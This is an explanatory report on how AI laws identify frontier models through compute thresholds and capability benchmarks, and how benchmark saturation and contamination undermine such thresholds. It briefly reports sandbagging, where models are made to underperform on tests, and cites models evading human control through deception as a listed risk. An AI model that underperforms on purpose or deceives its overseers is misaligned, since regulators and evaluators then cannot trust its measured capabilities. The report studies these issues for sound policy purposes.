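# Keeping AI capability tests in law up to date

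## How laws refer to AI capability tests

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) usually want their strictest rules to fall on the most capable models, often called "frontier" models. Capability tests are one way to identify them. Researchers give a model a set of tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems, and score the results. A law can then require a developer whose model reaches a certain score to, for example, report to a regulator, assess the model's dangers or publish a safety plan.

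AI tests become outdated quickly. Models improve until they all score near the maximum, test questions leak into training data, and researchers change how they run the tests. A law that relies on an old test can end up covering the wrong models. Legislators have mostly avoided this problem by not naming tests in their laws. They describe capability in some other way and let someone else choose the test, and the wording of the law largely determines who can replace the test.

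### Scores, thresholds and training compute

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes its main parts as a dataset whose items pair an input with the desired output, and a metric that turns the model's successes and failures into a number. If a benchmark has 500 questions and a model answers 400 correctly, its score is 80 percent.

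A law could set a capability threshold, the level of measured performance at which a legal obligation begins, at 80 percent on a 500-question benchmark. A developer would have no duties under the threshold if its model answered 399 questions correctly, and all of them if it answered 400. The law would have to specify which questions count, how to mark them and under what conditions the model takes the test. A model that can search the web or try several times will often score higher than the same model without that help.

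Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. According to the think tank Third Way, most laws that single out advanced models now rely on training compute.

California, New York and Illinois set a training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), while the European Union uses 10^25, according to Maldonado in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. A compute threshold is practical because developers can estimate compute before training begins, when there is no model to test. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes this advantage and the main drawback, that compute is only a proxy for capability. As training methods improve,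 developers can build equally capable models with less compute, and those models fall below the threshold.

Maldonado points to the opposite error, in which a fixed compute threshold covers too many models. No model on the market had passed 10^26 FLOP when the US government first used the figure in 2023. The first, Grok 3, came out in February 2025, and the research group Epoch AI projects roughly 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A capability threshold would catch the efficient models that a compute threshold misses, but if it stayed fixed, it too would cover more models each year as the field advanced.

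### A named test with a pass mark

The frontier-model laws of California, New York, Illinois and the EU do not name a benchmark to decide which models they cover. The closest example of a statute that names an AI test is a Virginia law on police use of facial recognition, which is no longer in force. Other US states may have similar clauses for facial recognition.

The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* allowed the state's purchasing division to approve a product for campus police only if the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, had evaluated it in the Face Recognition Vendor Test. The algorithm had to achieve "at least 98 percent true positives", or correctly recognise at least 98 of every 100 genuine matches, on one or more relevant datasets in a NIST report. It also had to show "minimal performance variations"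 across race, skin tone, ethnicity and gender, but the statute set no numerical limit for these. Vendors had to supply NIST results every year. The Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* applied the same test and pass mark to products for law-enforcement authorities across the state. The 2022 act behind these rules expired on July 1, 2026, according to the Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update*.

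By August 2023 NIST had renamed the test the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, but the statute and the 2025 purchasing directive kept the old name. This appears to have caused little trouble, since a report by the Virginia State Police (2024) cited the renamed test. According to the same report, the vendor's algorithms updated automatically during routine maintenance, so the software in use could differ from the software NIST had examined.

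A substantive change to the programme would have caused more difficulty. If NIST had closed it, the division could not have approved any newly developed product until the legislature amended the statute. If NIST had switched to harder photographs, the 98 percent standard would have become stricter without any vote.

The Virginia clause also differs from a frontier-model law because a high score earned permission, whereas in a frontier-model law it would bring extra duties. This matters once a test is saturated, meaning that the best models all score too near the maximum for it to tell them apart. A minimum standard for police software can still work when every product passes, but a threshold meant to pick out a few exceptional models fails if every model reaches it. A developer who wants to stay outside a frontier-model law also benefits from a low score. Eriksson and colleagues cite research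 showing that developers can program models to underperform on tests, which is known as sandbagging.

### A capability described in words

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), described dangerous abilities and left the test open. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly trained, widely applicable model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that showed, or that someone could easily modify to show, "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security". The order gave three examples:

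- making it substantially easier for non-experts to create or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically;
- evading human control through deception.

A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

This definition contained no tests, so none could become outdated, but this left uncertainty about how to apply it. Two evaluators using different tests could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and the order did not define a "high" level of performance. The first example also needs a baseline. Once older AI models already help non-experts, it is unclear whether to judge if a new model "substantially" lowers the barrier by comparing it with those models or with a world without them.

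Nobody had to settle these questions to apply the order's reporting duties. The order required the Department of Commerce to set the technical conditions for reporting and to revise them regularly "as needed". Until the department did so, the duties applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or more than 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

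Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for cyber capabilities only, and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes that determination. Developers take part voluntarily, and that section of the order creates no licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order does not define "covered frontier model".

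The White House said on August 3, 2026 that it had finalised the voluntary framework, but it did not release the document or the testing metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers as an unanswered question. Agencies can replace a test that is no longer useful without amending this order. Secrecy should also make test questions less likely to leak, but outsiders cannot check whether a new test is as demanding as the old one.

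### Benchmarks in common use

California's Senate tried another approach in SB 1047, a frontier model safety bill that Governor Newsom eventually vetoed. The version the Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect "similar or greater performance" to that of a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP "in 2024". The bill would have measured performance using "benchmarks commonly used to quantify the general performance" of leading models.

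The second limb was meant to keep the law useful as training methods improved. If by 2027 developers needed only a tenth of the compute to match a 2024 model, a model trained on about 10^25 FLOP could come under the law despite being far below the main threshold. The words "in 2024" mattered because they fixed the standard of comparison. An earlier version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* summarised, referred only to similar performance "as assessed by commonly used benchmarks". Without a date, one could read the comparison as referring to the performance achievable with 10^26 FLOP in the current year, which rises over time.

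When a benchmark stops distinguishing between models, developers tend to stop reporting it and move to newer ones, so the phrase "commonly used" would have kept up with current tests. But because the comparison with 2024 was fixed, anyone applying the definition in 2028 would have needed to know how a 2024 model performs on 2028 benchmarks, and old models often have no scores on new tests. An even more basic problem was that the definition relied on a comparison with a kind of model that nobody could buy or test at the time of the Senate vote. Grok 3, the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, appeared nine months later.

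The definition also did not specify which benchmarks to use. Developers report results on different sets of benchmarks, and a model can look stronger on one set than on another. The bill's final version dropped the capability comparison and added a minimum training cost.

### Comparison with the most advanced models

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, classifies some models by comparing them with the most advanced ones. Its heaviest duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, apply to those "with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models). According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, Article 51(1)(a) puts a model in this class if it is shown to have high-impact capabilities in an evaluation using "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that "match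 or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI ...". Neither provision specifies a test, a score or a model for comparison.

Article 51(2) adds a criterion that is easier to apply. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Maldonado explains that a developer can rebut this presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced models.

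Under Article 51(1)(b) the European Commission can also designate an individual model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, if the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces Annex XIII, the list of what the Commission must take into account:

- the number of parameters;
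- the quality or size of the training dataset;
- the training compute, or a combination of variables such as estimated cost, time and energy use;
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, including its autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use;
- its impact on the EU's internal market, which the annex presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to the model;
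- the number of registered end-users.

This approach handles progress well because the point of comparison rises whenever a better model appears. It is less reliable once a benchmark is saturated. If the best model scores 97 percent and a much weaker one scores 96, the weaker model wrongly appears to match the frontier. The Commission could still use the compute presumption or the other criteria in Annex XIII, so a stale benchmark would weaken the classification but not prevent it. The Commission can also amend the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks by delegated act, a binding measure that changes or adds to non-essential parts of an EU law.

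Article 3(64) compares models with a moving frontier. On its wording alone, a model that matched the frontier in 2025 but was far behind it by 2027 would no longer have high-impact capabilities, even though it could still do everything it could do before. That makes sense if the Act's purpose is to monitor the newest and least understood models, but much less sense if its purpose is to control a particular dangerous ability. Under recital 111, part of the Act's preamble, the developer of a designated model may ask the Commission to reassess it.

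### The developer's own tests

California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, leaves the choice of capability tests to the companies. Its strictest rules apply to developers of models above 10^26 FLOP with at least $500 million in revenue. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, requires each of these developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company defines and assesses its own thresholds for identifying capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it applies safeguards in response.

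The company thus writes both the test and the pass mark, and the statute requires it to follow them. Before or when it deploys a new frontier model, it must assess catastrophic risks under its framework and publish a transparency report, according to the National Law Review. California's attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

A company can easily replace an outdated test here, because it can revise its own document and must review it at least once a year. The weakness is that the company a stricter test would burden also decides whether to adopt it. John Bailey, in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Publication lets outsiders see and criticise a threshold, but it does not by itself give them a better test, and two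 companies can comply fully while measuring different things.

### Static and dynamic references

A legal text can refer to an outside test in two ways. A static reference adopts one fixed version, such as the 2024 edition of a benchmark, and later changes by the benchmark's owner have no legal effect. A dynamic reference adopts the test along with any changes its owner later makes. With a static reference, developers know exactly which test applies, but someone with legal authority must act each time the test becomes outdated. Dynamic references stay up to date without new legislation, but they give the test's owner, perhaps a university group or a company, some influence over whom the law covers.

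The test and the threshold need not behave alike, as the provisions above show.

| Provision | Test | Threshold | Who chooses the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia facial recognition law (expired) | Named NIST programme, no edition given | Fixed at 98 percent | Legislature; NIST controls the content |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Open | Described in words, with a temporary compute figure | Department of Commerce, for the reporting conditions |
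| SB 1047, May 2024 draft (never law) | Whatever benchmarks are in common use | Fixed at the performance of a 2024 model | Not stated in the definition |
| EU AI Act | "Appropriate" tools, including benchmarks | Moves with the most advanced models | Not named in Article 51(1); the Commission can supplement benchmarks |
| SB 53 | Developer's own | Developer's own | Developer |

Virginia's law is hard to classify. It named a test without a date or edition and required new NIST results every year, which suggests a dynamic reference, but the pass mark was static. This combination calls for caution because a score of 98 percent means the same thing over time only if the test stays equally difficult.

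### Statutory and regulatory definitions

The kind of legal text that contains the definition also matters. Legislatures write statutory definitions into acts, and agencies write regulatory definitions into rules. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* compares the two for the United States. Agencies can usually change their rules faster than Congress can amend a statute, and they often have more technical expertise. Statutes have greater democratic legitimacy and survive some court challenges that could defeat a regulation. An agency can clarify a statutory definition but generally cannot override it.

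A statute can give a general description, and a regulation can give a detailed, measurable version. Executive Order 14110 had much the same structure, although it was not a statute. The president supplied the broad description and told the Department of Commerce to work out the technical conditions. A named benchmark with a pass mark fits more easily in the regulation, where an agency can replace it without the statute being amended.

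Regulatory definitions also become outdated. In the 1990s and early 2000s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by how many million theoretical operations it could perform per second. Commercially available computers soon reached the limit, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly to avoid harming American manufacturers. Eventually the unit of measurement became obsolete, and for several years the controls were, according to the paper, "ineffective at best". The government then needed a different measure of computing power, which an agency cannot adopt if the law lets it change only the number.

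## How saturation is measured and what it does to a legal threshold

If a law required a regulator to replace saturated benchmarks, the regulator would have to decide when a benchmark is saturated. Researchers have proposed different rules for this, and the same test can be saturated under one rule but not under another. How much saturation harms a legal threshold depends on the kind of threshold. A saturated test can still show that a model has passed a fixed mark, but it cannot show which models are the most advanced.

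### What counts as saturation

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to distinguish statistically and are near the highest score that models can reach in practice. If only the first condition holds, they call the benchmark stagnated.

The leading models may all be stuck at 79 percent because they lack the same skill, and a new training method could end the stagnation by spreading their scores out again. Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract grid puzzles, as an example in conference slides on the same study. A regulator who dropped a stagnated test might lose one that was about to become useful.

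This definition does not use human performance. Two models can both outscore human experts and still differ clearly from each other, and researchers often measure human performance inconsistently or not at all. Models may saturate a test because they have mastered the task, so saturation does not always mean the test is bad.

### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues turn the definition into an index, S, that runs from 0 to 1. The index compares the gap between the scores of the best and fifth-best models with the gap that chance alone could produce. A high value means the top models are hard to tell apart.

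Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions. The best model scores 95 percent and the fifth-best scores 93 percent, a difference of ten questions.

The first step estimates the standard error of each score, which is the typical size of its chance variation. A model would probably score slightly differently on another 500 questions of the same kind. For a score s, written as a fraction, the formula is:

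SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / n_eff ), where n_eff = n^α

Here n is the number of questions and n_eff is the "effective" number. The parameter α, between 0 and 1, controls how much the size of the test counts. The default is 0.5, which makes n_eff the square root of n, so 500 questions count as about 22. Akhtar and colleagues chose this value because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would have dominated the results if they had used the full numbers.

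The second step combines the two standard errors into one for the difference between the models:

SE_Δ = √( s₁(1 − s₁) / n_eff + s₅(1 − s₅) / n_eff )

In the example this is √((0.0475 + 0.0651) / 22.4), or about 0.071. Chance variation in the gap is therefore about 7.1 percentage points.

The third step divides the observed gap by this figure to give the normalised range, R. Here R is 0.02 / 0.071, or about 0.28, so the gap is much smaller than the chance variation.

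The last step converts R into the index:

S = exp(−R²)

If the two models have the same score, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap between their scores grows, S falls towards 0. In the example, S is about 0.92.

Akhtar and colleagues divide the index into five bands: very low (below 0.01), low (0.01 to 0.3), moderate (0.3 to 0.7), high (0.7 to 0.9) and very high (0.9 and above). They treat a benchmark in the top two bands as saturated.

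The formula uses the best model's score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so it doesn't measure how far that score is from perfect. The index therefore tests only the first of the two conditions. On LiveBench, which its owners update regularly, the top models scored about 79 percent and S was 0.99. Akhtar and colleagues interpret this as stagnation, but someone looking only at the index would call LiveBench more saturated than a test on which models score 99 percent.

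### Results for 60 benchmarks

To see how common saturation is, Akhtar and colleagues collected 190 benchmarks from 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those that were text-only, had clear scoring rules and enough published results, and appeared in at least five reports. They then added benchmarks from widely cited papers and others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps. Twenty-three researchers recorded the age, size, format and other properties of the final 60 benchmarks.

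Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks had an S of at least 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9. The selection favours popular benchmarks, so the proportion cannot be generalised to all AI tests. The list resembles what a regulator would have found by looking for "commonly used" benchmarks, as California's SB 1047 proposed. It contains no dedicated test of biological-weapons or cyberattack skills, which are a main concern of frontier-model laws.

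Older benchmarks were saturated somewhat more often, at 54.5 percent of those over 60 months old compared with 42.9 percent of those under 24 months old. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age had one of the most consistent effects in a regression that included the other properties. The figure for newer benchmarks may matter more to a legislator, because it means that a test can become saturated within two years.

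Tests with more questions tended to be less saturated. This is partly because of the formula, since adding questions reduces the standard error and therefore lowers S even if every score stays the same. With the default α, a test with 16 times as many questions has half the standard error. Writing longer tests is still good advice, because they can detect smaller differences between models.

Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Crowdsourced benchmarks were more saturated, but they were also older, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from who wrote them.

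Several supposed safeguards made no clear difference:

- **Open-ended answers.** Benchmarks that ask for free-form answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones.
- **More languages.** Multilingual benchmarks looked less saturated, but they were 16 months younger on average.
- **Private questions.** The 56 public and four private benchmarks had similar results.

Akhtar and colleagues conclude from the last comparison that secrecy alone does not prevent saturation, though four private benchmarks are too few to show that secrecy has no benefit. Hiding the questions can keep them out of training data, but it cannot stop models from getting better at the task, so the classified cyber benchmarks that President Trump ordered in 2026 could also become saturated.

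The scores came from public leaderboards, which are often incomplete and use different testing methods. A legal rule based on such data would give developers some influence over the outcome. If a company withheld a strong result, a weaker model could move into fifth place, which would widen the gap and lower S.

### One test, several answers

The index in the 500-question example depends heavily on α. If α is 1 instead of 0.5, all 500 questions count and the standard error of the difference falls from 7.1 points to 1.5. R rises to 1.33 and S falls from 0.92 to 0.17, which moves the benchmark from "very high" saturation to "low" even though the models' answers are the same.

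Setting α to 1 gives the textbook formula for a percentage based on n independent questions. The default of 0.5 is a compromise for comparing benchmarks of very different sizes, and no statistical law requires it.

Real benchmarks show the same effect. Akhtar and colleagues give detailed figures for five of them, and the last column below shows the results of applying their formula to the same data with α = 1.

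| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between best and fifth-best (points) | S with α = 0.5 | S with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | Below 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | Below 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | Below 0.01 |

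Only 18.3 percent of the 60 benchmarks stayed in the same band when α went from 0.5 to 1. When Akhtar and colleagues compared the best model with the third-best instead of the fifth-best, 48.3 percent stayed. The benchmarks' ranking by saturation changed much less, with rank correlations of about 0.9. Akhtar and colleagues also report that most benchmarks that changed band moved only to a neighbouring one, although three of the five in the table moved by two or three bands.

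A stable ranking is enough for research into which kinds of benchmark last longest, but a regulator deciding whether to retire a particular test needs a yes-or-no answer, and that answer changes with α.

Even with α fixed, whether a test counts as saturated depends on the criterion used. Akhtar and colleagues also describe an ordinary significance test, which treats the top models as similar if the gap between them is no more than 1.96 times its standard error. With α = 1, that limit is 2.9 points in the example. The actual gap is 2 points, so the models count as indistinguishable even though S is only 0.17. An S of at least 0.7 would require a much smaller gap, of no more than about 0.6 standard errors. A law that retired tests when the top models "cannot be statistically distinguished" would therefore retire this one, while a law that retired tests only when S reached 0.7 would keep it.

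Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) use a much simpler rule in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). They count a benchmark as saturated if the three most capable models are within one percentage point of its natural ceiling, usually 100 percent. The 500-question test is not saturated under this rule, since even the best model is five points short.

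| Rule | Result in the 500-question example | Would the rule retire the test? |
|---|---|---|
| S of at least 0.7, with α = 0.5 | S is 0.92 | Yes |
| S of at least 0.7, with α = 1 | S is 0.17 | No |
| Gap within 1.96 standard errors, with α = 1 | Gap is 2 points, limit is 2.9 | Yes |
| Top three within one point of the ceiling | Best model is 5 points below | No |

The JRC rule and the default index differ in the same way on a real benchmark, MATH-500. Its top three scores in Akhtar and colleagues' data were 99.2, 99.0 and 98.3 percent. The third is 1.7 points below the ceiling, so the JRC rule would keep the benchmark, even though the default index places it in the highest band.

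The JRC rule is easy to check and needs no estimate of chance variation, but a regulator who relied on it would miss tests like LiveBench, where the top models' scores are close together but well below 100 percent. The regulator would also have to retire a 100,000-question test on which the top models scored between 99.1 and 99.9 percent, although a test that large could probably still distinguish them.

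Faulty questions complicate the rule further. If the answer key is wrong for 25 of 500 questions, a model that answers everything correctly will score only 95 percent. Hobbhahn and colleagues would let the regulator lower the ceiling to account for this. With a ceiling of 95 percent, the test would become saturated once the third-best model reached 94. Discovering errors in the answer key could therefore end a benchmark's legal use even if the models had not changed.

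Whether a test is saturated also depends on how it is run. Hobbhahn and colleagues thought that MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, might be almost saturated. But many of its best scores came from elaborate methods, such as showing the model 32 worked examples and keeping the best of eight attempts, and they expected the test to remain useful under simpler conditions. They also included HumanEval, a programming benchmark, in their proposed set, though they acknowledged it was plausibly already saturated. This suggests that people can disagree about how to apply even a precise rule.

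A law that retires tests "when saturated" should therefore specify the formula (including α, if it uses the index), the number of models to compare and the cut-off. It also needs to specify which published scores count and who determines the ceiling. Otherwise, a developer and a regulator could each choose a defensible method that gives the result they prefer.

### Fixed and relative thresholds

A fixed threshold is met when a model reaches a set level, such as 80 percent on a named benchmark. A relative threshold depends on how the model compares with the current leading models. Saturation weakens relative thresholds far more than fixed ones.

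With a fixed threshold of 80 percent on the 500-question test, a model that scores 95 percent has clearly passed, because its standard error is about one point under the textbook formula. This is true even though four other models score almost the same. Chance could change the result only for models close to the threshold, such as one that scores 81 percent with a standard error of about 1.8 points. The test can be used this way for years, provided that the questions have not leaked into training data.

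If legislators decide that 80 percent now covers too many models and want a threshold that only the strongest will reach, however, they will need a harder test. The five leading models score between 93 and 95 percent, so any threshold set among them would depend on ten questions or fewer. A threshold above 95 percent would depend on the last 25 questions, some of which may have wrong answer keys.

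A threshold based on an older model's performance is also fixed, as with the 2024 comparison in SB 1047. A saturated test can still show whether a newer model meets the threshold if the older model scored well below the maximum, but if the older model scored near the maximum, a weaker model could appear to match it.

The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend raising the threshold as models improve, so that it always separates the weakest model in the leading group from the strongest model outside that group. A saturated test is least able to separate these two models, and Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend phasing such tests out.

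Much depends on what it means to "match" the most advanced models. If it means getting an equal or higher score, a single question could decide whether a company has the Act's heaviest duties. If it means being statistically indistinguishable from the leader, more models are covered as the test gets less precise. In the 500-question example, with α = 1 and the usual significance test, any model that scores at least about 92 percent matches the leader's 95. With α = 0.5, the index's default, 75 percent is enough. That default would be a poor choice for classifying models, because a model could make five times as many mistakes as the leader and still count as its equal.

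Saturation also makes it harder to prove how a model compares with the leading ones. A developer trying to rebut the Act's compute presumption must show that its model is weaker than the leading models, which is hard to do with a test on which they all score about 95 percent. If the Commission wants to classify a model that falls below the compute threshold, it must show that the model is about as capable as the leading ones, and similar scores on a saturated test are weak evidence of that.

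Akhtar and Reuel mention Article 51 of the Act as an example of benchmarks in governance. They warn that fixed lists of benchmarks may be especially vulnerable because officials often cannot update them quickly enough. They consider saturation most dangerous when a test also has known flaws, since high scores can then give false confidence that a question about capability has been settled.

### When tests can no longer rule out danger

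AI developers have already run into this problem with their own tests for dangerous abilities, which matters for laws that rely on developers' thresholds, such as California's SB 53. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety and capability report released with the model in February, distinguishes two kinds of test.

A rule-out test covers skills that a dangerous model would need. If a model fails, Anthropic can conclude that it lacks the dangerous ability, but a pass doesn't settle whether the model is dangerous. A rule-in test is harder, and a pass is evidence that the model does have the ability. Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out tests, so they become less useful as models improve.

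Anthropic described its automated biology tests as "largely saturated" and said that they no longer helped to rule out its higher risk level, which concerns substantial help to state weapons programmes. Opus 4.6 was the first Claude model to pass the lower thresholds on all six short computational biology tasks. It also did better than human experts on another biology benchmark.

Anthropic relied instead on trials with people and on expert testing. In one trial, PhD-level experts used the model to plan a difficult virology procedure, and their plans contained an average of 6.6 critical errors out of a possible 18. An average below 1.8 would have concerned Anthropic. It had previously treated an average below 4.5 as an important warning sign, but lowered the figure after further analysis and expert advice. The change made the warning level harder to reach, although an average of 6.6 would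 have been reassuring under either figure.

Such trials are slow and hard to compare. Participants had three days with Opus 4.6 but four with its predecessor, Opus 4.5, which may explain why they made fewer critical errors with the older model. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the higher risk level, but said that confidently ruling out that level was becoming difficult. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the decision to release the model but thought the process behind it was "breaking down".

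According to the same report, Opus 4.6 had saturated all of Anthropic's cyber tests. It solved nearly 100 percent of the tasks in the Cybench benchmark with 30 attempts at each, and 66 percent of those in CyberGym with one attempt. The CyberGym score is far below the maximum, so that test would not be saturated under the JRC rule. Anthropic appears to use the word more broadly, for tests that no longer help it to track progress. If lawmakers took the word from company reports without defining it, the law would be ambiguous in the same way.

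Harder cyber tests soon made the differences between models visible again. In its July report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic added two benchmarks, which placed the model above Opus 4.8 and below the more powerful Mythos 5. By September, Mythos 5.1 was well ahead of Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. However, it takes further work to find which score on a new test corresponds to an old threshold.

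The September report also includes a test that works for a fixed threshold but not for ranking models. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions with images, human experts averaged 22.1 percent, while Mythos 5.1 scored 58 percent, Mythos 5 scored 59 and Opus 5 scored 55. On an older version of the testing software, the order of Opus 5 and Mythos 5 was reversed, with Opus 5 at 59 percent and Mythos 5 at 56. Anthropic did not consider these differences meaningful. A legal threshold at the level of human experts would have covered both models under either version, but a rule covering only the top scorer would have applied to a different model each time.

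Once a model passes every rule-out test, someone has to decide how to treat it. Anthropic has used two different defaults. It said it was hard to be fully confident whether Mythos 5.1 could significantly help people with basic scientific training make known biological or chemical weapons, so it assumed that the model could and applied the corresponding safeguards. For online influence campaigns, a version of the model without safety training scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher risk tier. Anthropic classed this result as "inconclusive" because the test appeared saturated and used simulated targets instead of real people. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 still used its influence-campaign test to rank Opus 5.5 between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

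Anthropic also relies less on yes-or-no thresholds than it used to. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, the safety policy that the company adopted in February 2026 puts more weight on overall assessments of risk. Legislators are less free to do this, because a developer needs to know whether a duty applies. But they can decide whether duties apply when test results are inconclusive. If duties begin only when a test demonstrates a dangerous ability, a model with inconclusive results is exempt. If duties instead apply until the developer rules the ability out, that model is covered, and saturated rule-out tests will bring in more models over time, including some harmless ones.

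## Contaminated, faulty and outdated tests

A test that still separates the leading models can give misleading scores for other reasons. Its questions may have leaked into training data, its marking may be wrong, or testers may have changed how they run it. It may also measure something other than the ability that worried the legislature.

A frontier-model law covers a model that should be exempt if the model's test score is too high, and exempts one it should cover if the score is too low.

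### How test questions get into training data

A test is contaminated when its questions, or close variants, are in a model's training data. This often happens by accident, because developers train models on huge amounts of text and code from the internet, where many benchmarks are available with their answers. An AI agent, a model that can use tools such as a web browser, may also find the answers during the test itself. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that surveys miss this second route when they define contamination as an overlap between test and training data.

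Developers usually try to remove test questions from their training data, but their filters mostly search for matching text. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) checked how well this works for Olmo 3, a model with public training data, by looking for "semantic duplicates", which pose the same problem as a test question in different words.

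Every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, had at least one such duplicate, as did 76 percent of the test problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. No standard filter removed more than 6.5 percent of the duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues also found exact copies of at least 49.5 percent of the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic, another benchmark. Olmo's developers have since fixed this error.

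It is debatable whether all of these duplicates should count as contamination. One MBPP exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and programmers have written such functions many times for reasons unrelated to any benchmark. A law that excluded contaminated questions would have to specify how similar a training example can be to a question before the question is excluded.

### How researchers detect contamination

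Outsiders seldom have access to a model's training data, so most methods look for signs of contamination in its answers. The most direct sign is that the model recites the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes an experiment on four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question, then let it keep writing after it had answered.

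Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out other questions from the same test that were not in its input. It reproduced 96.3 percent of the HumanEval programming tasks together with their reference solutions, and in one case it repeated a spelling mistake from the original. The figure for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base was 9.1 percent. A low figure doesn't prove that a model is uncontaminated, because the experiment counted only exact matches.

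Another method compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cut-off, the date when its training data ends. A model that does much better on the older questions has probably memorised some of them. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2023 example in which GPT-4 regularly solved easy Codeforces problems published before September 5, 2021, but none of those added later.

More recent comparisons are less clear. According to *LiveMedBench* (2026), 32 of 38 models did worse on medical cases published after their cut-off than on the full set, but the largest drop was only about 4 percent. Some of the decline may also have come from new medical knowledge that the models lacked. *InteractBench* (2026) reports no sudden drop for six recent models in competitive programming.

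A model may have memorised test questions even if its scores do not drop on questions published after its training cut-off. In *Test of Time* (2025), researchers had a language model reword questions from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark on which scores were known to fall after the cut-off. The rewording did not change the answers, but scores no longer fell. A drop does not prove memorisation either, since newer questions may be harder.

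A parallel test avoids the problem of dates by giving the model new versions of the same questions. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Schrödinger's Code Repository* for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which a model must fix a problem in a real open-source program. They reworded the task descriptions, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote some of it, without changing what the programs did. For example, a class called QuerySet could become LedgerSuite.

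All four models tested solved fewer of the disguised tasks, with drops of 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. In the three models for which each change was tested separately, new names lowered scores the most, and new task descriptions lowered them little or not at all.

As a control, they disguised 110 tasks that were newer than one of the models, GPT-5.4-mini. It solved 19 of them (17.27 percent) with or without the disguise, so the disguise itself does not seem to make tasks much harder, though with so few solved tasks the control could have missed a small effect. Some of the drop on the older tasks may also reflect useful knowledge, since a human programmer who knows a popular program well would also be slower if someone renamed everything in it.

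### How much contamination inflates scores

The table compares the size of the effect in three recent works.

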